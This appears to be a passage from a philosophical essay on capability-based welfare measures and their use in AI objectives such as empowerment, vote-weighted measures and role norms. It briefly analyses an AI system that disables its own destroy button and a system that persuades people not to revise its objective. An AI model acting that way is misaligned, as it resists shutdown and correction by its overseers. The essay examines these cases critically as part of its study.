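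Capability theorists still miss part of why the monk stays, which is that his life has a purpose outside his own well-being. Gandhi's fast of 1932, which was partly a protest against untouchability, is similar in this respect. Wells describes it using Sen's distinction between well-being and agency. Gandhi was free to eat and chose to go hungry, so his well-being was low even though he had a high degree of freedom to achieve it. He was also exercising his freedom to pursue a moral aim that he put above his own welfare, but an index of well-being freedom records only that food was available.

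A community that limits its children's schooling presents a different difficulty, because the children haven't chosen anything yet. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's formal education after the eighth grade, when most are about fourteen. A capability theorist can't simply offer these children more school and respect a decision to leave. Many adult capabilities depend on what people did as children, so Nussbaum accepts that a government may make children attend school.

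Rawls also requires such communities to teach children their rights and prepare them to support themselves. Nussbaum asks for more, including critical thinking and a cultivated imagination, and she notes that the elementary schooling Adam Smith admired in Scotland would now shut a person out of most jobs. Parents who want their children to stay on the farm may reasonably object that critical thinking leads people to leave, and they are right that it does. The case for overriding them is that a girl of fourteen may grow up to disagree with her parents when it is too late to give her back the years of schooling she missed. A secular family and a religious one can both accept this reason, since neither would want the other to raise a child who couldn't leave. But it justifies enough schooling to make leaving possible, and doesn't obviously justify as much as a school can provide.

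The last case is a woman of thirty who doesn't value autonomy. She wants her elders to choose her husband and her work, and thinks that people who make these choices for themselves are lonely and usually wrong. Pettit's account can accommodate her as long as the elders decide because she wants them to. But suppose she also wants the decision to be irrevocable, because she thinks a marriage she could leave is a lesser kind of marriage. A government that preserves her right to leave is acting against her view of the good. It has a decent reason, because it can't tell in advance which women will regret such a promise. Rawls would preserve that right too, so she has the same complaint against him as against Nussbaum.

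### Whether capabilities are neutral, and whether they should be

The political theorist Eric Nelson argues that the capability approach fails the test of neutrality that Sen and Nussbaum accept. They defend capabilities much as Rawls first defended primary goods, as things it is rational to want whatever else one wants. Nelson rejects this defence and thinks the same doubt applies to Rawls. The example of the woman who wants an irrevocable marriage supports his view, because she has no use for the freedom to leave. Rawls met a similar difficulty by redescribing primary goods as what people need as citizens. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly limits the list of capabilities to those people need to escape oppression and function as equal citizens. Her shorter list is easier to defend to everyone, but like Rawls's standard, it may not entitle the old monk to a ramp.

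Arneson raised a different problem in the paper that compared Smith and Jones. People have countless capabilities they care nothing about, such as being able to trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, so we need a way to pick out the ones that matter. If each person's own preferences do this, we are measuring people's chances of getting what they want, and capabilities add little. If something else does, we need an objective account of the good. Arneson has since become sympathetic to perfectionism, so he wouldn't regard the second result as a disaster. Sen tries to find a position between the two by relying on values that survive public discussion. This lets him agree with Nussbaum that claims of justice shouldn't simply follow existing preferences, since injustice often shapes them, without accepting that a philosopher should write the list.

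Séverine Deneulin, who works on development ethics, doubts that a government can stay neutral between conceptions of the good once it has to act. Its policies will promote some conception, whatever its ministers say about freedom. This is hard to dispute for anything that costs money. A council that pays for a library instead of a shrine expands one capability and not another, and it must have thought the library was worth more, or at least that more people would use it.

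The political philosopher Rutger Claassen concentrates on paternalism. Nussbaum says that governments should normally promote capabilities and let people choose their own functionings, but she allows exceptions, such as for children and for some matters of health, safety and dignity. Claassen thinks some exceptions are more or less unavoidable and some could grow. A man who takes up heroin at twenty may destroy his ability to choose much else at forty. If a government can stop him in order to protect his later capabilities, it is not obvious why it can't also forbid him to smoke, ride a motorcycle or take a vow of poverty. Claassen suggests that a short list of capabilities, low thresholds and some personal responsibility for one's choices would limit this growth. Each of these would also reduce what the approach can do for people like Sen's disabled man, though not necessarily to nothing.

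In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) explains why capability theorists keep moving between options (capabilities) and outcomes (functionings). They emphasise capabilities because they fear paternalism and want people to decide what to do with their options, but they also fear fetishism, which leads them back to functionings, since it would be strange to value the freedom to eat and not mind whether anyone eats. Carter thinks they could remove every trace of paternalism only by also valuing freedom as such, regardless of what it is freedom to do. Elsewhere he argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque, and not looking inside them to assess their abilities.

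If respect goes that far, officials shouldn't care how the monk uses his options, and perhaps shouldn't rate them by how worthwhile they are. This is partly right, since the monk doesn't want a caseworker asking why he has stopped playing sport. But Sen's disabled man needs somebody to notice that he can't climb stairs. It seems officials could respect both men by finding out what stops people from doing things, without asking why they don't do the things they can. Officials would still need a rough idea of which obstacles are worth removing, so some of the paternalism Carter objects to would remain.

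Lowry thinks a small departure from neutrality is worthwhile. He keeps Rawls's principles, including income as the general standard, and adds an "inclusion principle" that requires society to reduce disadvantages linked to disability in social and personal life. For this purpose alone, citizens would draw up a public ranking of valuable activities. They would ask whether it is important that disability not prevent people from doing an activity, rather than whether the activity is important for them or whether everyone should be free to do it. Someone could therefore vote for accessible ski slopes and publicly funded sit-skis and still oppose a subsidy that makes skiing cheaper for everybody.

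*Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry, 2011) argued that this kind of perfectionism is compatible with, and even follows from, at least one familiar form of neutrality. Whichever label is correct, the proposal seems fair to the monks. They can agree that a disabled skier should be able to get up the mountain without agreeing that anyone ought to ski, and the skiers can take the same view of access to the chapel.

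Wells thinks that many of Sen's critics expect a complete theory from him, when he usually means only to show that other people's measures leave out something important and to suggest a better way of looking at a case. This defence is fair, but it is little help to anyone who wants to program Sen's approach into a machine, since an optimiser needs a rule that covers every case.

### When a system maximises a capability index

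Sen pointed out in 1979 that a government could use an index of capabilities to pursue equality, but could also use it as utilitarians use utility, judging each claim by how much it would add to the index. The table shows how much this choice matters, using two plans to build a college on the monastery's land and invented scores for three capabilities. The scores are the same for every resident of the valley.

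| Plan | Schooling | Work | Religious community | Average | Meets a floor of 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Build on half the land | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Build on all the land | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | No |

A system that only has to keep everyone above the floor rejects the plan to build on all the land. It does not rank the other two plans, so the residents can debate them and vote. A system that maximises the average chooses to build on all the land, even though this raises the average by less than 0.02 compared with building on half. It also needs a weight for each capability. The table uses equal weights, and nobody was consulted about them. If religious community had half the weight and each of the others had a quarter, building nothing would come first.

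Maximising capabilities has one clear advantage over maximising welfare. In the earlier example, the system gained 0.6 points a year for each monk it persuaded to adopt the other community's way of life. An index of capabilities would not reward this, because if a career in business was already open to the monk, taking it up adds nothing to his capability score.

But the system would have a new reason to interfere, because commitments reduce people's options. A novice could still become a teacher, a builder or a father, and each year in the monastery makes some of these less likely. The system could keep the index higher by persuading him to put off his vows, and by giving similar advice to a couple who want six children or a violinist who practises all day. A floor, which guarantees each person only a minimum set of options, avoids most of this interference. As long as the monk could leave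 and live decently, the system has no reason to interfere, however many other lives he has given up.

Capabilities are also hard to measure. Nobody can observe the lives a person might have led, so, as Lowry explains, a society usually has to infer capabilities from functionings. If one group is much less likely than others to achieve something, there may be an obstacle, and the government should consider whether to remove it. By this method, monks who have vowed not to own property would appear to face a severe obstacle to owning it. An official who noticed this would ask them about it and take no further action. A system that maximises an index built from the same data would keep trying to raise their rate of home ownership unless its designers had allowed for such vows. It could also raise the score by pushing everyone else into the functionings it measures, although the point of using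 capabilities was to leave that choice to them.

The index also leaves out some of what Sen cares about. The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon's *Amartya Sen* (2015) notes that he treats personal liberty and fair procedures as concerns that capabilities don't fully cover. A system could expand everyone's options by taking the monastery's land without a hearing, and the index would not reflect the missing hearing.

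The monks might do well under such a system for years if the retreat house gave enough people in the valley somewhere to go, but the system would protect the monastery only while doing so raised the score. Pettit would say that people in this position aren't free, because they depend on a favour that someone can withdraw. If the monks had a right to a minimum of land and quiet, and could enforce it in court, they wouldn't need to worry each year about whether the retreat house had drawn enough visitors.

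## AI objectives that reward options rather than outcomes

Someone still has to choose which capabilities a capability index includes. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid needing such a list by designing systems that increase how much people can do, without determining what they want or whether it is worth wanting. A council using such a system might be able to serve everyone's freedom without rating how well anyone lives.

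### When an AI system benefits someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, keep the list but add each person's own values. They start from a person's capability set, $Q$. Its subset $Q^*$ contains the lives that meet a minimum on every basic capability, such as Nussbaum's ten. $M$ contains the lives that no other available life beats by the person's own considered values. Those values can have several dimensions, which the model doesn't add up, so $M$ may contain many different lives. It may also contain lives that fall below one of the minimums, and London and Heidari mostly respect a person's choice of such a life if the person could do otherwise.

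An AI system must leave at least one life in $Q^*$. It also must not take away a life in $M$ unless it leaves the person one at least as good by their own values. To benefit someone meaningfully, it has to improve $Q^*$ or $M$. A smart speaker that plays music on command adds to $Q$, but for most people it changes nothing they care about. A meal planner may do much more for a woman with early memory loss who loves to cook.

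London and Heidari also describe five ways to fail, several of which they illustrate with a monitoring device in an older woman's home. If her daughter installs it for safety when the woman cares more about privacy, that is unjustified paternalism. If the daughter threatens to stop helping unless her mother accepts it, that is coercion, and if the daughter hides how much it records, that is deception. Exploitation means steering someone's choices for another person's profit. The most general failure is domination, in which one person has enough power over another's circumstances to get the choice they want, regardless of what the other person values.

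This account would treat the monk well, since it judges his life by his own values. But the condition on $M$ is very strict. If the ambulance road spoils the monastery's silence, and no other life is as good by the monks' values, the road is impermissible even though the monks can accept the reason for building it. A system would also have to know everyone's values to apply the condition. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to automate it. That is sensible, but it leaves open what a system should pursue.

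### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the notation of Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is what the person does over the next few steps, and $S'$ is the situation that results. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the result before we know what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference is the part the person controls. We take the maximum over all the ways the person could mix their actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of different results.

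Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can open four doors, A to D, for someone. With all the doors shut, the person can only stay put, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Opening B and C gives three possible results, since the person can stay put or go through either door, and raises their empowerment to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing, because A is too small to get through and D leads to the same place as C.

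The figure is lower when chance affects where an action leads. Someone who can choose between two rooms by pressing one of two buttons has 1 bit. If the buttons send the person to the wrong room one time in ten, the figure drops to about 0.53 bits. If they do so half the time, it drops to zero, although the person may still end up in either room.

### Assistants that don't ask what people want

The usual alternative is an assistant that guesses a person's goal from their behaviour. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where four heavy blocks trapped a person and the assistant could move them. When the person's goal was one of two that the assistant considered, guessing always worked, in 2.6 steps on average. When it was neither, guessing worked only 55 per cent of the time. Sometimes the assistant moved a block onto the goal, and the person then waited beside it and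 gave no further clues. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but it took 4.8 steps.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game, with an automatic copilot. They trained one version of the copilot partly to increase a rough proxy for the player's empowerment. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this version, compared with 17 per cent with an ordinary copilot. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, so the craft never landed.

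*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models. The researchers trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer had a decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to the comparison assistant 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test, a simulated programmer solved hard problems nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one given ordinary fine-tuning.

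This kind of freedom is modest but useful, though it may not suit everyone equally. A language model estimates what is predictable from what people usually write, so a programmer with unusual aims may find the assistant finishing her code in the usual way. This is a small problem in programming because she can reject the suggestion, but it could matter more if the assistant were helping her plan her life.

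In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested a robot in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot treated every open square as somewhere the person might want to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without being told where the person was going or that it shouldn't stand in the doorway.

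### Whose options

These experiments involved only one person at a time. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, and trained assistants to help one user. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

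| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowering the user harmed bystanders less than guessing the user's goal did, especially when the assistant was powerful, but it still often harmed them. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the two people's combined empowerment. This helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but users reached fewer of their goals. The researchers point out that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

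Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer that favours people with the fewest options. They measure person $h$'s power as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,2}$$

where $C_{h,g}$ is roughly the probability that $h$ would attain goal $g$ if they tried, discounted for delay. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. The system then combines everyone's power as

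$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. At $\xi = 1$, if the monk and a neighbour each have two options, nothing the system does for the neighbour can make up for taking away the monk's choice. But two neighbours can outweigh him. If each goes from two options to eight while he goes from two to one, $P$ rises. To protect him against a thousand such neighbours, the designers would need to set $\xi$ at about 10. That choice is mainly about fairness between people, and a designer could make it without a view on prayer.

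### Trivial and important options

Heitzig and Potham also build in something that looks like neutrality between ways of life. Their measure of a person's power can depend on how many goals the person can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals these are. Being able to join a monastery counts exactly as much as being able to start a company or paint a garden gate.

This result is hard to avoid without taking preferences into account. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions has to measure freedom of choice by counting options. The conditions are that two people with only one option each are equally free, whatever the options are; that two options always offer more freedom than either alone; and that adding the same new option to two menus never changes which menu offers more freedom.

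Suppose Anna can spend Sunday only at church, and Beth can only watch channel one. Neither has a choice, so they are equally free, and they stay equally free if each can also visit a sister. By the same reasoning, someone who can only visit a sister is as free as someone who can only watch channel two, and they stay equally free if each can also watch channel one. So a choice between channel one and a sister gives as much freedom as a choice between the two channels. Anna, who can choose between church and her sister, is therefore exactly as free as someone who can choose between two channels, and less free than someone who can choose between three.

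Pattanaik and Xu call counting options naive, and Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, writes of its "profound arbitrariness". In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways to give more credit for options that differ from one another without using anyone's preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result.

If we know what Anna wants, we can value her menu by its best option, but then we are back to satisfying preferences, and the other options count for nothing. Foster describes a more promising method for someone whose preferences are unsettled. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. This stops a third television channel from outweighing church, provided that wanting to go to church is on the list of possible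 preferences. But if the list contains every conceivable preference, one menu beats another only if it contains everything in the other and more, so most pairs go unranked. Whoever writes the list therefore has a great deal of influence over the ranking. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) proposes combining the diversity of a person's options with that person's own preferences, which would at least let Anna decide how much a channel is worth.

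Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by how likely people are to have them. That would deal with the garden gate, but it would also put minorities at a disadvantage. If 60 of 100 residents want a short commute and two want silence, silence gets a thirtieth of the weight given to a short commute.

Even simply counting options requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide when two results are different. If the system's model of the valley distinguishes six kinds of shop but not a quiet afternoon from a noisy one, restoring the quiet adds no options to the count. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that errors in the model's level of detail or its set of possible goals could mislead the system. But two designers could each build an accurate model and still disagree about which details matter.

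### Promises and communities that are hard to leave

A system that maximises options, like one that maximises a capability index, has an incentive to discourage commitments. If adopting a child reduces the ways of life a couple could take up next year from eight to two, their power in Heitzig and Potham's sense falls from 3 bits to 1. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains assistants to maximise empowerment, describes such conflicts between a person's goals and their range of options as perhaps the main risk of the method.

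Heitzig and Potham's system would delay the adoption rather than forbid it, because always refusing would make adoption a goal nobody could attain, which would lower the score. In one of their examples, a person presses the wrong button one time in ten, and the system asks for one confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. That is a reasonable way to treat a mistaken click. One extra question also does little harm to a couple who have thought about adoption for three years, though repeated advice to wait might harm them.

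Some commitments create options. Someone who couldn't commit to repaying a loan wouldn't get a mortgage to buy a house. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to make binding commitments for a similar reason, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A far-sighted system would therefore support many promises. It has more trouble accounting for commitments that people value because they are final. An adopted child benefits from knowing that her parents can't send her back. The system would count any options that this security may give her later, but few parents adopt a child to increase their family's options.

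London and Heidari deal with self-binding better, because they ask what the person values. They approve of software that a man installs to stop himself sending messages when he is drunk, although a system that only counted his options that evening would treat it as a loss. But they stress that he installs it himself and that the restriction is limited in time and extent, so the example doesn't settle how to treat a lifelong promise.

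Communities can have the same problem. Suppose twenty families farm a terraced hillside and have agreed that nobody may sell their land to outsiders. If the system gives each family the right to sell, every family gains an option. But once three have sold, nobody repairs the upper walls, and the other seventeen lose the life they had chosen. A system that foresaw this might still allow the sales, because the money from its land would let each family take up any of several other lives. Limits on leaving can trap people, and the system would be right to object to many of them. But it would have a reason to keep making exit easier even after everyone had a decent way out.

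### Whether to keep options open

A defender can reply that closing an option by mistake is worse than leaving one open by mistake, because it may be impossible to undo. Economists have long recognised that flexibility is valuable to people who don't yet know what they will want. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who doesn't yet know whether she would prefer teaching or civil engineering, and so has reason to want both available.

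The value of keeping her options open depends on how unsure Jill is. Suppose the right career is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4, she can't switch later, and waiting a year would settle the question but reduce the value of her choice by 1. If she is 70 per cent sure that teaching is right, choosing it now is worth 8.2 on average and waiting is worth 9, so she should wait. If she is 95 per cent sure, choosing it now is worth 9.7 on average, so she should start teaching. A system that counts her options for the coming year would favour waiting in both cases.

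Waiting can also close options. A couple aged thirty-nine who put off having children may be deciding not to have them, and someone whose father is dying can't postpone looking after him. The argument for keeping options open gives a system good reason to check before acting when it knows little about the people it affects and the harm would be permanent, as when it is about to drain a marsh or end a child's schooling. It is a much weaker argument for maximising options, because on almost any day a person who puts off a commitment has more options. An objective that rewards options is neutral between prayer and business, but it favours people who like to keep their options open over people who want to settle.

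Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can disable both its pause button and its destroy button. It will usually leave the pause button working, because people can undo a pause, but disable the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently end the help it gives. This result is awkward because the system would have closed that option to a community that wanted to live without it for good.

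## Letting people choose, weight or revise the measure

The community that wanted to live without the system had never agreed to its objective. Engineers chose it, as designers or philosophers chose most of the earlier measures. An obvious remedy is to let the people affected choose the measure and change it when they change their minds.

### A vote on the weights

Suppose the council asks 100 residents how much weight the measure should give to material well-being, with the rest going to spiritual well-being. Seventy say 0.7, and the other thirty, all monks, say 0.2. The median answer is 0.7 and the mean is 0.55. In the earlier example of the two communities, the one around the business park got the whole budget whenever material well-being had more than half the weight, so it gets everything whether the council uses the median or the mean. The monks' answers lower the mean but don't change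 where the money goes.

They matter more if returns diminish. With the logarithmic returns used before, the monastery's community gets 38 per cent of the budget under the median and 47 per cent under the mean. But the mean rewards exaggeration. If the monks say 0 instead of 0.2, the mean drops to 0.49, and a system with constant returns then gives the monks the whole budget. The other residents can respond by saying 1, which raises the mean back to 0.70. Nobody gains by exaggerating under the median, but the median doesn't depend on how far the monks' answers are from everyone else's.

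A vote still gives every resident an equal say, which the designers' choice did not, and the losers can campaign to change the result. That answers much of the complaint that a few experts had appointed themselves to judge how others live. For one building grant that is probably enough, since Rawls leaves such decisions to ordinary politics. But if the same weights are used to run the school and the planning office for thirty years, seventy people's conception of the good governs the other thirty residents, and the monks may not much care whether it came from a designer or from their neighbours.

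Regular votes on the measure would help, but they give the system a reason to interfere. If it is maximising today's measure over thirty years, a vote in year five to change the weights will lead to decisions that score worse by today's measure. The system therefore scores higher if it can persuade residents to keep the current weights.

Developers of language models already pool people's judgements in a similar way. They ask raters to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that pooling many raters' comparisons like this is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. This rule does not separately record how strongly a rater feels. They also warn that if most raters are insensitive to something, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained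 on their judgements will almost certainly do harm, even though every rater counted equally.

They suggest several alternatives to simple majorities. Developers could choose raters from the people a decision would hurt most, who also tend to know most about the harm. They could give some people a veto, such as copyright holders who refuse to let a model imitate their stories, although most users would enjoy the results. When disagreement is serious, they could give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. A veto would protect the monks' silence, but it would also let one monk block the ambulance road. Somebody has to draw up a list of the interests that deserve a veto, much like a bill of rights.

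AI companies have also consulted the public about how their models should behave. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. After training on these principles, the model showed less social bias and did as well as before on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, where respondents disagreed with it. The company turned down some requests, such as those for custom political content, because it judged them too risky.

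OpenAI found that the public's rankings of answers mostly agreed with those of a model told to apply the Spec. It acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may have come from that training. These exercises were mainly about how a model should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues want future exercises to ask people directly which conceptions of well-being should count. A majority could do the monks the most harm in exercises of that kind.

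### A measure for each community

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They want users and communities to decide what flourishing means, rather than have a majority decide for everyone. They call it consented guidance when a user asks a system to hold them to their own long-term goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else defines or enforces the goals.

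One proposal is a market in which companies sell the basic model and other organisations supply the values. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and a religious community might write its own norms into an add-on. Members who disliked the result could copy the add-on and change it, or leave. Many bodies would oversee the systems, so no single company or government could decide for everybody.

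This seems a good arrangement for private advice, if it works. Laukkonen and colleagues note that a user's description of their background can steer a model's opinions only so far in practice. They also cite evidence that standard alignment training makes a model's answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. A monk who selects the monastic setting might therefore get much the same advice as the entrepreneur, with only superficial differences such as more mentions of prayer.

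Letting people choose their own measure works less well when they share a place. Suppose the firms in the business park want lorries to deliver at night and the monks want quiet after eight. The monks' assistant recommends a ban and the firms' assistant recommends a depot. Each recommendation is right by its own measure, but only one can be carried out. The monks can't change the valley's traffic for themselves alone, the way a user can delete an add-on.

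The council could divide money more easily than silence, by giving each community the same amount per resident and letting each spend it by its own measure. To do this, the council would need a view about fairness but not about prayer. But the valley also needs one hospital and one main road, and equal grants don't settle where to put them.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest new forms of arbitration to find deals that benefit both sides. Perhaps the park could buy quieter lorries or pay for thicker chapel windows. Such deals are well worth looking for, but they depend on what happens if the two sides don't agree, and whoever sets that default largely decides how much weight silence gets. Suppose night deliveries are worth 30,000 euros a year to the park and the monks can raise 10,000. If lorries may run unless the monks pay to stop them, they will run. If they may run only with the monks'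 consent, the park can offer 20,000 euros and the monks can still refuse.

Giving each community its own measure also moves some of the disagreement inside the communities. The child whose parent bought the homeschooling package didn't choose it. A novice who wants more contact with the outside world may find that older monks have voted to have the monastery's assistant discourage him. Being able to leave helps the novice more than the child.

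Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has its own standpoint, writing that "we cannot maintain a view from nowhere". They add that many people will find any target for alignment less than ideal or even harmful. Their position is roughly liberal. They want to anchor AI systems to values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least don't rule them out, while accepting that some cultures reject these values.

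Some of their suggestions go further than tolerance requires. They propose judging whether an assistant helps someone flourish by whether the person's sense of autonomy increases and whether the person moves from impulsive desires to reflective ones. A monk who has promised to obey his abbot might do badly on autonomy. They also say that any account of flourishing should respect traditions such as the Buddhist idea of freedom from craving, yet they mention that "material non-attachment, at scale, may stymie economic progress and innovation". That may be true, but they would need to explain why it counts against the monk's way of life.

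Their research plans contain a related tension. They say that nobody can collapse flourishing into a single reward signal, but they want future work to turn it into metrics that machines can understand. These positions are compatible as long as the metrics stay separate. Once someone adds them up to compare two products, the result will be much like the flourishing score that Ruan and colleagues proposed.

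### Principles people can accept for different reasons

People who can't agree on a measure may still agree on some rules. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines support the same political principles for their own reasons. The monk may support religious freedom because he thinks forced faith is worthless, and the entrepreneur because she doesn't want anyone telling her what to do on Sundays.

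One approach to AI is to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend this kind of approach, and note that Gabriel, who applied Rawls's theory to AI in courts and welfare agencies, makes similar arguments. They find it appealing because it doesn't need a universal account of which consequences are better.

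A clear example of such a principle is the rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate crimes against humanity. Almost any reasonable doctrine gives people a reason to support that rule. But this agreement covers much less than a welfare measure does. It would rule out persecuting the monks, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between a retreat house and a business park.

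The veil of ignorance might take people further. If the residents didn't know whether they would turn out to be monks, they would presumably want some protection for the monastery. How much depends on how they reason, as the work of the economist John Harsanyi illustrates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe his theorem, which assumes that everyone in a society, and the system deciding for them, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and that they share the same beliefs about the facts. If the system also prefers one outcome to another whenever every individual does, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

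$$U(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility from the outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi used his own version of the veil to argue that they should be equal. A risk-neutral person who might turn out to be anyone should give each possibility the same probability, and would therefore choose the outcome with the highest average utility.

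Suppose one plan for the valley gives each of the seventy other residents a welfare of 10 and each of the thirty monks 2, while another gives them 8 and 6. The averages are 7.6 and 7.4, so Harsanyi's chooser takes the first plan. Someone who cared most about the worst possible outcome would take the second. Rawls's parties reason more like this second person, although they compare primary goods rather than welfare. The veil stops the residents from favouring themselves, but it doesn't settle how cautious they should be. Assigning these numbers also requires someone to put the welfare of the monks and their neighbours on one scale.

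The residents of a real valley will never choose from behind a veil of ignorance, and they may never agree on anything important. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow the norms people would have agreed to if they had bargained. This takes much less time and effort than real negotiation, and any contract needs some of it, because nobody can write down every case in advance. It is also open to abuse, since a system could tell a monk who objects to a new depot that he would have consented to it.

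*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells its models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This caution seems even more important when the prediction is about a whole community, because no particular person is there to correct it.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose avoiding welfare targets altogether by holding each AI system to the standards of its job. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, which its designers can know without a theory of the good life.

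They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. When raters judge which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, they usually aren't reporting which one they would like to receive, just as a judge at a dog show can give first prize to a poodle without wanting to own one. On this view, the raters' choices are evidence about what makes a good assistant, and that standard is the real target of the training.

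In this account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants or assume that what they wanted in one setting carries over to another. It allows for hard choices in which neither option may be better. It treats people's values as something that can matter more than their immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also refuses to help its user harm other people.

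Unlike a system that maximises welfare, an assistant like this would help a novice who is unsure about his vows think about the decision. It would tell him what it knew about life inside and outside the monastery, without pretending to know which life was better. His leaving would not raise any score it was trying to maximise. Advising one novice would also not give it the authority to redesign the valley.

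The monk might object that this already takes a side. An older monk advising the novice would not stay agnostic about God, and might think an adviser who did was failing the novice. Laukkonen and colleagues, who take up the argument about roles, say a tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator should follow fair procedure. But a teacher in a monastery school and a teacher in a secular one may disagree about what good teaching is. The more a role involves forming someone's character, the harder it is to describe the role without some view of how people should turn out.

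Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and that they will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a metric for ranking every outcome. This is convincing for many of the jobs an AI might do. The monk can accept that a piece of software shouldn't take on his abbot's role. He and the entrepreneur could probably also agree that a planning system must tell the truth, publish its reasons and hear from the people its decisions affect.

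They would still disagree about what it should decide. A human planner who follows every professional rule still has to choose between the retreat house and the business park, and so does a machine in the same job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who disagree can each run their own AI system where it has little effect on outsiders. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous where one person's system does serious harm to others, and they hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. In the valley, role norms could get the system to set out both plans honestly and leave the choice to the council. This would be better than letting it maximise a score, but only because the council would make the decision.

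### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Two of the leading developers have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and neither description consists of a welfare score to maximise. Anthropic issued a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that by good values they mean care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

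OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

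Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's values, which he describes as rules of action, with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI has played down earlier instructions such as "love humanity". Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be good, wise and virtuous. But a company can hold that ideal for its model's character without requiring users to live up to it, just as a hospital can require compassion of its nurses but not its patients.

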